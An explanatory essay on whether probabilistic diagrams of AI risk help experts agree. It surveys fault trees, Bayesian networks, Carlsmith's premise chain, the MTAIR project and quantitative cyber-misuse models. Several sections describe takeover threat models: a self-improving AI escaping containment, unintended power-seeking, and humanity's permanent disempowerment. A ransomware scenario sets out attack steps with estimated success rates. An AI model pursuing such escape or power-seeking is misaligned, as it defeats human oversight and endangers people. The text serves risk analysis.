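# Do shared probabilistic diagrams of AI risk help researchers, policymakers and funders agree?

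## What does it mean to make a world model explicit, and what would count as agreement?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes large-scale harm, up to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). AI governance is the attempt to steer the technology through laws, standards, company policies and international agreements. People who work on either have to reason about events without precedent. They do this from a world model, which is a person's beliefs about what causes what, and how likely it is, in some part of the world. (Machine-learning engineers use the same phrase for a component of an AI system.) For example, a researcher may believe, without ever writing it down, that competition will push companies to release systems before anyone has tested them properly, and an official may believe, also without writing it down, that the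 threat of lawsuits will hold the companies back.

Some researchers propose drawing such beliefs as diagrams, often with probabilities attached, and sharing the diagrams among researchers, policymakers and funders. They expect this to help the three groups find where they disagree and coordinate their actions.

### The coordination claim

Meyer (2025) describes a "coordination crisis" in the introduction to *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis in philosophy and economics. Technical researchers develop safety methods with no clear route to implementation, policy specialists draft rules without technical grounding, and funders cannot tell where more money would do the most good. Meyer attributes much of this to incompatible frameworks and lists three consequences: risks that none of the communities addresses, duplicated work, and interventions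 that backfire, such as a safety standard that favours established companies and speeds up risky development elsewhere. Meyer proposes a formal model of each camp's beliefs that everyone can inspect and compare. Meyer also built software that extracts such models from written arguments, following an earlier team that mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements by hand in the *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

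The evidence for the diagnosis is thin. Meyer opens with an imagined policy adviser who has twelve contradictory reports on her desk, then supports the charge of duplication by rating the overlap between pairs of research programmes as "medium" or "high" in a table, without explaining the ratings. One pair rated "high" is embedded agency (how an agent can reason about a world that contains it) and comprehensive AI services (a forecast in which advanced AI arrives as many specialised services), which address quite different questions. The historical parallel is also weak, because Meyer credits the world's survival of the nuclear age to shared theory, international institutions and hotlines together, which leaves the contribution of shared theory unclear.

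Meyer has also narrowed the claim by the thesis's *Conclusion*. The project began from the idea that experts mostly talk past each other, so translation tools would bring coordination. Meyer came to think that disagreements about values, priorities and acceptable risk would remain even with perfect communication, and that tools can clarify these disagreements without resolving them. Meyer leaves measuring any improvement in coordination to future research.

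The remaining claim, which is still substantial, is that some of the fragmentation comes from unstated beliefs about causes and likelihoods, and that stating them in a common form would reduce it. Unstated beliefs could be contributing to the fragmentation even if stating them didn't help, because people might read each other's diagrams and carry on as before.

### Ways to put a world model on paper

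In his lecture *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008), who builds social simulations, argued that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model. While the model stays in someone's head, nobody can see its assumptions, check whether they are consistent or work out what follows from them. Once it is written down, a critic can change one assumption and see how this affects the conclusion. Epstein thought people would still need to use judgement, but that their judgement would be better considered.

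Suppose an expert says that misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, will "likely" lead to catastrophe. Meyer writes in the thesis's *Discussion* that a modeller would have to ask what probability "likely" stands for, what causal pathway leads to the catastrophe, what assumptions the claim depends on, and what evidence supports it. Different kinds of diagram address different questions on this list.

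An argument map uses boxes for statements and arrows for reasons for or against them, while a causal diagram uses boxes for events or quantities and arrows for causal influence. The two look alike and are easy to confuse. If a company's safeguards do badly in a test, the result belongs in an argument map as a reason to expect failure in use. In a causal diagram, arrows run from weak engineering to both the test result and the later failure, but not from one to the other, because the test doesn't cause the failure. Meyer adapts a text notation for argument maps so that its hierarchy stands for causal influence, as the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* explains, and a reader who misses this change will misread the diagrams.

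Causal loop diagrams show processes that feed back on themselves. The modeller marks each arrow with a plus if the two quantities it connects move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions, then follows the arrows to see how each loop behaves. A loop is reinforcing if a change sets off effects that amplify it, as when one company's releases push its rival to release sooner, which puts more pressure on the first company. A loop is balancing if the effects counteract the change. According to *Seven methods for mapping systems*, an overview of mapping techniques, people don't usually analyse these diagrams formally, though they often use them as the first stage of a simulation.

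Safety engineers work in the other direction, backwards from the accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* presents the fault tree as a deductive method. The analyst puts the failure of the whole system at the top and asks what combinations of smaller failures would produce it. The analyst joins the smaller failures with an AND gate if all of them must occur, or with an OR gate if any one is enough. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, each with probability 0.1. If the accident requires both failures, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If either failure is enough, its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

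A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes and arrows, without loops, in which each box lists the probabilities of its states given the states of the boxes that point to it. An influence diagram adds boxes for decisions and boxes for values, which record how good or bad each outcome would be. People can then use it to rank options as well as forecast events.

The arrows of a Bayesian network need not be causal. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an online tutorial, distinguishes graphs that only describe how variables are associated from graphs that model how the data were generated. With suitable probabilities, a graph in which wet grass points to rain fits a weather record as well as one in which rain points to wet grass. Only the second correctly predicts that wetting the grass with a hose won't make it rain. Comparing policies requires the causal reading, which Meyer adopts.

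### What an arrow, a gap and a table commit someone to

An arrow in a causal diagram means that one thing may directly affect another. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, add that "direct" is relative to the level of detail, because the modeller may have left out steps in between. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore draw diagrams with different numbers of boxes. Two quantities joined by an arrow can vary together but don't have to, because effects along two routes can cancel out.

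Leaving an arrow out of a causal diagram is a stronger commitment than drawing one. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, called a diagram's substantive assumptions "negative causal assertions" and said the missing arrows express them. In his example, farmers fumigate soil to protect their oats from eelworms. He draws no arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the yield, and so asserts that those worms affect the crop only through conditions after treatment. Readers look at the arrows and can easily miss an omission like that one. Greenland and Pearl mention another unstated commitment, which is that a complete causal diagram includes every common cause of the things in it.

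A box's probability table shows how strongly the boxes that point to it influence it. For each combination of those boxes' states, the table gives a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event assuming another has happened.

A network of three yes-or-no boxes shows how the parts work together. All its numbers are invented. Call its author Ana. She draws an arrow from "wide deployment" of some AI system to "safeguards fail", and another from "safeguards fail" to "serious harm". Her tables hold five numbers:

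- Wide deployment has probability 0.5.
- Safeguards fail with probability 0.2 if wide deployment happens, and 0.02 if it does not.
- Serious harm follows with probability 0.3 if safeguards fail, and 0.01 if they hold.

To find the probability that safeguards fail, Ana weights each case by how likely it is:

P(failure) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11

The same step gives the probability of harm:

P(harm) = 0.11 × 0.3 + 0.89 × 0.01 = 0.0419, or about 4.2%

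Ana can now estimate what a policy would do. If a regulator blocked wide deployment, the probability of harm would fall to about 1.6%; if deployment were certain, it would be 6.8%. She can also infer causes from effects. If she learns that safeguards have failed, she should raise her probability of wide deployment from 50% to about 91%, because most failures in her model follow deployment. If she learns instead that a saboteur disabled the safeguards regardless of deployment, she should stay at 50%. Pearl's paper formalizes this difference between observing a state and setting it.

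Ana's drawing has no arrow from deployment to harm, so it implies her claim that deployment causes harm only through failed safeguards. Someone who worries about how people will use a system that works as intended would reject this claim and add the arrow. The harm box would then need four probabilities instead of two. Suppose harm has probability 0.05 when deployment is wide and the safeguards hold, and the other entries stay the same. The total risk rises modestly, to about 5.8%, but the case for spending on safeguards changes more, because perfect safeguards would reduce Ana's risk to 1% and the critic's only to 3%.

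With the extra arrow, the network needs seven numbers, as many as it takes to describe three yes-or-no events without assuming any independence among them. Ana needed only five because she left that arrow out.

Ana's network may also be missing a box. Suppose fierce competition makes companies deploy widely and become careless about safeguards. Competition would then explain part of the difference between 0.2 and 0.02, and blocking deployment would prevent fewer failures than the network predicts.

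### Five things that "agreement" can mean

If Ana shows her network to Ben, a funder, and the meeting goes well, that could mean any of five things. Evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

Ana and Ben may each come to understand the other's view without changing their own beliefs. One way to check is to have Ana fill in Ben's tables as she thinks he would, have Ben fill them in himself, and compare the two. A nod, or Ana's report that the diagram was clear, is not enough to show that she understands his view.

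Two people may agree on where their disagreement lies. Suppose Ben puts the probability of serious harm at 16.7%, four times Ana's figure. His diagram has the same arrows as hers, but he thinks wide deployment has probability 0.9 and that safeguards would then fail with probability 0.6. If Ana adopts only his figure for deployment, her risk rises from 4.2% to 6.3%. If she adopts only his figure for failure, it rises to 10%. (The two increases add up to less than the whole gap because the probabilities multiply.) The reliability of safeguards is therefore the better candidate for a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of the main dispute. Evidence of this kind of agreement would be that both people name the same crux when asked separately, and that their conclusions change when the answer to it changes. The method only helps with disputes about something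 the diagram includes. If both accepted 4.2% but only Ben found that risk tolerable, their disagreement would not appear in any probability table.

Measured agreement is how similar participants' beliefs are when each person is asked separately. To show that a diagram produced it, researchers need private answers from before and after, and preferably a second group that talked for just as long without a diagram, since discussion alone may bring people closer. The result also depends on which beliefs researchers compare. A third person, Cara, might think that safeguards fail with probability 0.03 overall, that harm follows with probability 0.3 if they fail, and that harm has probability 0.034 even if they hold. Her total risk is 4.2%, the same as Ana's. But perfect safeguards would lower Cara's risk only to 3.4%, so she and Ana have good reason to vote differently on a grant for safeguards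 research.

Perceived consensus is participants' own report that they agree. It is easy to study because a questionnaire at the end of a workshop can measure it. Ana and Ben could both endorse the sentence "safeguards may fail under wide deployment" and believe they agree, even though she puts the probability at 0.2 and he puts it at 0.6. People who agree can also seem to disagree because they use different vocabularies. Meyer expects formal comparison to uncover this hidden agreement, and expects experts to differ less about causal structure than about probabilities. Both expectations rest on theoretical argument, and Meyer says they have not yet been validated empirically.

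Joint action is a decision or commitment that several parties carry out together, whether or not their beliefs match. For example, Ana might support compulsory incident reports because she fears failed safeguards, while the critic who added an arrow to her drawing supports them because they would expose misuse. Joint action leaves public evidence, such as a jointly funded programme, a treaty, or a rule that several agencies enforce. It is harder to show that the diagram influenced it.

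A common model also doesn't guarantee action. Meyer compares AI development to two situations from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both may defect even if they understand this perfectly. A stag hunt is more hopeful. Each player would cooperate if confident that the other would, so seeing the other's beliefs on paper could help.

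The proposal is meant to improve coordination, so its most important outcome is joint action. The *Research Proposal* for Meyer's project, which requests about $200,000 over twelve months, lists four measures of success, which are the accuracy of the extracted diagrams, how easily policy staff can use them, whether people say they intend to adopt them, and whether different worldviews converge as evidence accumulates. None of these measures counts decisions that people made together.

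People can agree in all five ways and still be inaccurate. Ana, Ben and Cara could settle on one network, with the same arrows and the same tables, and all be wrong about how often safeguards fail. Reaching agreement might even have made them less accurate. When people err in different directions, the average of their separate estimates tends to be more accurate than most of the individual estimates, and a discussion that pulls everyone towards the most confident speaker loses that advantage. Checking accuracy requires comparing forecasts with events. That is feasible for a question such as whether a given safeguard will fail within the year, if enough similar questions are resolved. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there is no such record, and the group's agreement is not a substitute for it.

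## Which models of AI risk have people drawn, and how do they work?

Between 2016 and 2023, the main hand-built models of AI risk all described ways AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In 2025, several groups began using methods from nuclear and aerospace safety to model narrower harms as well, such as companies' losses to hackers who use AI. This change matters for agreement because people have more evidence for checking claims about hackers than claims about the end of civilisation.

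### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. The tree's top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which is an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. It produces more and more intelligent successors, a process known as takeoff, until one is powerful enough to dominate the world and uses that power catastrophically.

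The tree requires six conditions to hold together:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

If any one of these conditions is missing, this kind of catastrophe can't happen, so each is also a place to intervene. Barrett and Baum added five interventions as decision boxes: setting up review boards for risky research, encouraging safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using other AIs to restrain it. They drew a separate arrow from the review boards to each type of seed AI, because a board might stop a large dedicated project but have little control over an AI that emerged from existing computer networks.

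The tree branches quickly below its six conditions. Under one of them, Barrett and Baum divide attempts to make goals safe into three approaches: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong, and each of these five failures can happen before or during takeoff. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 boxes for this one condition, and anyone calculating a risk would need a probability for each.

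The gates matter as much as the boxes. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they restate this with "and". If the two failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.5, the probability that containment fails would be 0.75 with "or" and 0.25 with "and". The "and" version fits the rest of their account better, since an AI that never takes off does not need containing. Elsewhere they label a gate "AND/OR?" because they are unsure of the logic. They suggest that a modeller could assign a probability to each version of the gate and calculate the risk under both.

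The structure of Barrett and Baum's tree comes from published literature. They included no probabilities because they thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They proposed using the tree for communication and as a foundation for later calculation, but didn't report any actual uses. They listed governments, companies, universities and funders among those who could carry out the interventions. Baum later advised a team that attaches numbers to its diagrams, according to the acknowledgments of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

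### A map of the dispute, and the attempt to quantify it

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a map of the arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its boxes contain hypotheses that researchers disagree about, and the lines between boxes show which hypotheses bear on which others. The map has no probabilities, so a reader can use it to find the key disagreements but not to calculate how much each one matters.

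The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend this map into a model that people could calculate with. The team drew on a literature review and conversations with experts, and divided the subject into modules. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, describes a model that starts with analogies and general prior beliefs about intelligence. The model then covers the technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence, the project's term for the advanced AI it studies, and how fast such systems might improve. Another module covers learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with an objective of its own. The remaining modules cover the effects of safety research and how things could go wrong.

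The modules connect disputes that people usually have separately. For example, researchers disagree about whether advanced AI will behave like an agent with goals. The answer affects how plausible it is that the AI would try to modify itself or design successors. That affects the chance of a very fast takeoff, which affects the chance of catastrophe. The model ends with two main kinds of catastrophe. In one, a misaligned system or a coalition seizes a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, people gradually lose control without anyone seizing such an advantage.

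In MTAIR, an arrow from one box to another means only that information about the first should change the estimate for the second. The first need not cause the second. This suits a map of a debate, where an analogy with human evolution can change someone's forecast without causing the outcome. But the team also wanted the finished model to support planning, which would require separating the causal arrows from the others.

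The team built the model in Analytica, commercial software that displays a calculation as nested influence diagrams. Users can open a module, see its boxes and replace the numbers in them. The team planned to ask experts for probabilities and then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs and records the range of results. A user could have chosen one expert's beliefs, or a weighted average of several experts', and watched the forecast change.

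MTAIR left that second stage unfinished. In *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the series of posts that introduced the model, the team described a preliminary version and asked readers for objections. The 2022 report describes an initial implementation that can accept probabilities, and presents it as a way to enable better discussion. Meyer's automated approach builds on MTAIR, as does a 2023 model that members of the project produced by starting from a much smaller argument that already had numbers.

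### Carlsmith's six premises

The smaller argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and released in 2021. It is a premise chain, an argument split into steps whose conditional probabilities are multiplied to give the probability of the conclusion. The steps concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are AI systems that have advanced capabilities, can make and carry out plans, and are strategically aware, meaning they understand what gaining power over people and resources would let them do.

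| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 0.40 | 0.208 |
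| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith multiplies his own probability judgements to get 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. The multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises, but critics dispute whether people can make such judgements well.

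In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. A doubling like this could come from a large change to one probability or smaller changes to several. Raising the fifth probability from 0.40 to 0.80 and leaving the rest unchanged would bring the total to 10.3%. Raising each of the first five by 15% (to roughly 0.75, 0.92, 0.46, 0.75 and 0.46) would give the same total. Someone deciding whether to fund research on alignment or on resisting a takeover would need to know which of these had happened, but couldn't work it out from the total alone.

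The chain also limits how much each premise can raise the total. Becoming certain of the third premise would raise it from 5.1% to 12.8%, while becoming certain of the sixth would raise it only to 5.4%. The third premise is therefore a much better candidate for a crux, at least for someone who starts from Carlsmith's numbers and thinks his total is too low.

A premise chain doesn't include the probability of catastrophe if a premise fails. Ana's network included a small probability of harm even when safeguards held, whereas Carlsmith's chain counts only one route to catastrophe. His 5% therefore excludes other routes, such as people deliberately using AI to build weapons. Two people could agree on all six of his numbers and still disagree widely about the total risk from AI.

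The models also differ on whether losing control to AI is itself a catastrophe. Carlsmith's last premise is that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and he is 95% confident of this. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself catastrophic, and that whether catastrophe follows depends on what the superintelligence does next. They call this assumption contestable and say they don't mean to endorse it.

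### From single numbers to distributions

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. In 2023 members of MTAIR put his argument and the reviewers' answers into an interactive Analytica model, which they explain in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They hoped to improve communication between people who dismiss one another as "doomers" and "accelerationists".

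They restated the argument as seven conditions. The main change was to separate whether misaligned systems could cause a global catastrophe from whether the human response would be enough to stop them from taking over. Users set six probabilities with sliders in a web browser, and the model multiplies them and displays the running result. The arithmetic is the same as in Carlsmith's report, but users can apply it to their own beliefs.

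The user can then replace these inputs with the reviewers' answers, which imply a median risk of 9.15% but differ enormously. The modellers point out that two meteorologists seldom give a 15% and an 80% chance of rain for the same day, while experts on AI risk often differ by that much. They doubt that any single average of such answers could be a credible basis for a decision.

To solve this, they treated the experts' answers to each question as if they were a sample from a larger population of opinion, and fitted a probability distribution to them. Because the answers are themselves probabilities, the result is a distribution over probabilities, or a second-order distribution. The model displays it as a curve. For any level of risk on the horizontal axis, the height of the curve gives the share of experts who would put the risk above that level. According to the fitted curve, about 10%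 of experts would put the probability of catastrophe above 17%, and about 5% would put it above 27%.

This curve shows how the experts' opinions vary, not that some event has a 10% chance of happening. It assumes that the reviewers represent expert opinion in general, which is doubtful because Open Philanthropy chose them. Under standard probability theory, someone who has to act and trusts all the experts equally needs only the curve's mean. The spread is still useful because it shows that the experts disagree too much for a single figure to represent them.

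The curve also leaves out some of the disagreement. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the question, and their entries in the model are blank. They may disagree with him more deeply than someone who accepts the division but gives his premises low probabilities. A method that fits distributions to answers can represent those low probabilities, but not an objection to the division itself.

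The modellers partly addressed this by adding arguments that do not depend on the chain, such as comparisons with past technologies or the idea that humans could lose their place as the most powerful species. The user rates how strongly these arguments support the conclusion and decides how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's. A user who thinks the chain is too speculative can give it less weight without saying which premise is wrong. This records general scepticism honestly, but two users can reach different totals because of weights that neither can easily explain.

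### Methods from safety engineering

AI companies' safety policies commonly use "if-then" rules. If a test shows that a system has reached a dangerous level of capability, the company applies a matching set of safeguards. The engineers and risk analysts who built the 2025 models object that the same capability can do a lot of damage or very little, depending on who has access to it, what they want, and how well their targets defend themselves.

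In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) fills in the steps between capability and harm for six risks, without estimating probabilities. Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is an AI model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The other five risks are cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. A flowchart for each risk shows an example route from hazard to consequence.

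Chin's flowcharts run forward from a hazard, while Barrett and Baum worked backward from a catastrophe. Working forward makes it easier to see where someone could interrupt a particular sequence, and Chin intends the charts mainly for designing assessments and safeguards. But the sequences are only examples, so blocking every step on a chart wouldn't necessarily eliminate the risk.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors for numerical estimates. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely a sequence of failures is to damage a reactor core, and the method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. In the AI version, assessors start from a taxonomy of a system's "aspects", including its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use. They consider how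 each aspect could lead to harm, trace the path through society to that harm, and record their evidence and assumptions. Software then combines their estimates into a report card to inform decisions by developers, evaluators or regulators.

Engineers assessing a power grid can combine known failure rates for its generators, transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network has no comparable parts, and that an AI system might fail in ways its designers never considered. They therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, often an order of magnitude wide. Suppose an assessor puts the yearly probability of an accident between 0.001 and 0.01, and its cost between $1 million and $10 million. The expected yearly cost then lies between $1,000 and $100,000, a hundredfold range. Such an estimate may separate an urgent risk from a negligible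 one, but it won't settle a close choice between two safeguards.

### One model step by step: ransomware

The most detailed of the new models come from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine Bayesian networks for cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each network estimates the yearly economic damage from one kind of attack as a product:

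expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The team estimates these four factors first for attackers who get no real help from AI, then for attackers who have AI systems of a given ability. The difference is the uplift, the extra harm that AI makes possible.

In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal group of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a known flaw in an internet-facing system, copies each company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom of around $100,000. It rents its ransomware from a larger criminal operation for a share of the proceeds.

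**The number of attackers.** No register of such groups exists, so the team estimated their number in stages. It assumed that three large ransomware operations have 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones have 50 each, for a total of 700. It then assumed that about 200 of these are groups of the right kind and that 40% of those attack companies of the right size. Of the remainder, it assumed that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. This leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

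Because the steps are public, a critic can argue with each of them. The team's own evidence suggests that about 80 ransomware operations exist, but the calculation includes eight. The team's sources also differ on how often ransomware gangs steal data. The calculation uses one source's figure of 40%, but another source found data theft in 96% of the cases it studied. Using 96% instead would raise the estimate from ten groups to about 22.

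The team estimated the number of attempted attacks per year in three ways. The estimated working time for each attack implied about 150 attempts for a group of ten. Records of successful attacks, combined with an assumed success rate of 10%, implied 350. Assuming that a group needs about one ransom a month to keep its members motivated gave 400. The team trusted the estimate based on working time most, so it settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500.

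To estimate the probability of success, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, to break the attack into steps. It treated scouting and preparation as certain to succeed. Each remaining step has a probability of success given that the attacker has completed the one before it.

| Step | Most likely value without AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
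| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find valuable systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather files worth stealing | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the victim's systems | 80% | 60–90% |
| Obtain a ransom | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the first nine central values gives 6.4%, and including the ransom gives 1.9%. At those rates, ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year would complete about 128 attacks and collect about 38 ransoms. The team had assumed a 10% success rate when it used past successes to estimate 350 attempts a year. A rate of 6.4% would have given about 550. This mismatch shows that the factors are less independent than the diagram suggests, though the model can still be useful.

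To estimate the effect of AI, the team needed a measure of its ability that others could reproduce. It chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. It ranked the problems by difficulty and asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every problem up to a given level.

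The experts answered through a modified Delphi process, in which people estimate privately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lay between them, which came to 50 sets of answers. Superforecasters, generalist forecasters with unusually accurate records on short-range questions, led the discussion between the two rounds.

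The answers varied in quality. Experts should generally have been less certain when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between that distance and the width of an expert's range ranged from 0.08 for one person to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and one gave the same answer at every level of ability. The estimates were also much more spread out for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

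The team turned each answer into a distribution and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. For every sample, the computer picked one expert at random and drew all the factors from that expert's answers. This keeps each expert's answers together, which affects the result. If one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.9 each and another gives them 0.1 each, their products are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging the experts at each step and then multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it ignores that the expert who gives one step a high probability also gives the other a high probability.

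The output is the ratio of damage with AI to damage without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raised the chance of breaking in from 60% to 70% and the chance of running code from 50% to 60%. The probability of a successful attack would be 1.4 times as high. If AI also led to 1.5 times as many attempts, the total damage would be 2.1 times as high. An error in the baseline can cancel out of such a ratio. If the team had missed most of the world's ransomware groups, but AI helped those groups as much as the ones the team counted, the ratio would still be 2.1, though the figure for yearly damage in dollars would be wrong.

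Human experts had time for only one of the nine scenarios, which was about ransomware. For the rest, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists, and had one human expert check the results. When the model also answered for the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates for quantities were up to 70% lower, and its estimates of the increase in total risk were much lower, in places less than a tenth of the human ones.

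Modelled risk is higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The rationale generated by the language model was that clumsy AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also point to the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. This can lower the result because the formula for quantities sets the mean at (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. With limits of 1 and 40 attackers and a most likely value of 10, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator kept the 10 but narrowed the limits to 5 and 15, the mean would fall by about a quarter, to 10, even if the estimator did not mean that AI reduces the number of attackers.

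Murray and colleagues hope that security teams, test designers, AI companies and regulators will use models like these. They also expect published numbers to help experts find exactly where they disagree, and the whole proposal for shared diagrams depends on a similar claim. They did not compare their nine experts with a group that discussed ransomware without a model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. For now, they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

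### Will there be a catastrophe, or how much does AI add?

Barrett and Baum, MTAIR and Carlsmith examine whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Murray and colleagues study how much an AI system with a given level of ability raises the yearly damage from a given crime. Wisakanto and colleagues fall in between, since they assess a particular system but want to include catastrophic harms to society. Murray and colleagues' narrower question has the advantage that the harm already happens every year, and police forces, insurers and security companies record some of it. Anyone can also rerun the benchmarks.

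These records are still poor. Victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputations, and criminals don't publish their failures, so estimates of each step's success rate rely mostly on judgement. The effect of AI is even harder to observe. Murray and colleagues say that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of their four factors, which is why they rely on experts. Researchers could measure part of this connection in a controlled test that gives AI to only some attackers, but they can't run such a test with a state's intelligence service or with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Loss statistics alone won't reveal AI's effect, because they don't include what the losses would have been if criminals had no AI.

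Some of Carlsmith's premises are easier to get evidence about than others. People can observe whether companies are able and eager to build APS systems, so they will eventually know whether the first two premises are true. Experiments on current systems may provide evidence about the third. For the fifth, permanent disempowerment, researchers have no past cases from which to estimate a frequency. If people did observe it, the evidence would come too late to help.

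The newer models are grounded in evidence partly because they leave things out. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI, and they don't model how defenders would respond, with or without AI. Their method also has trouble with attacks that nobody carries out today, because it expresses the increase as a multiple of a baseline, which is zero for those attacks. The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime, let alone from AI.

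Murray and colleagues argue that regulators could agree more easily on a limit to expected harm than on a limit to capabilities. This is plausible for ransomware, since most people accept that losing money to criminals is bad and can compare amounts. But someone who expects AI to take over and someone who thinks the idea is absurd could agree on every number in the ransomware model, because they disagree about Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, which the model doesn't include.

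## Can language models extract the diagrams from written arguments?

Diagrams of AI risk take a long time to build by hand, and they go out of date when people revise their estimates, as Carlsmith did. A language model can draft a diagram from a written argument in minutes. In tests so far, the text supports most of the arrows that the best language models draw, but these models miss many of the arrows that the authors drew. They can also add arrows and numbers that don't reflect the author's views.

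### From a paper to a network

Meyer's software, AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), works in five stages, described in the thesis chapter *AMTAIR* (Meyer, 2025). It converts a document to plain text and picks out the passages that contain arguments. A language model then extracts the causes and effects and estimates their probabilities. Other code turns the result into a table, builds a Bayesian network from it, and displays the network as a diagram in which users can click on a box to see its probabilities.

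The language model writes the causal structure in ArgDown, a plain-text outline with the final outcome at the top and each cause indented below its effect. Meyer's example is a short passage arguing that artificial general intelligence will probably improve itself rapidly and might then seek resources and try to preserve itself, which would threaten humanity unless alignment is solved. The extracted outline has four boxes in a line: development of general AI, intelligence explosion, power-seeking, and existential risk. It has no box for solved alignment, although the passage says the danger depends on it and a funder of alignment research would look for it first.

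The software then writes a question for every probability the network needs. The language model adds its answers to the outline, and Meyer calls the result BayesDown. Some answers are in the text as numbers, and others have to be inferred from words such as "likely". For missing values, Meyer proposes a maximum-entropy rule, which assumes as little as possible. It assigns 50% to a yes-or-no event when there is no other information. But an author who doesn't mention a probability may have a firm view of it, or none.

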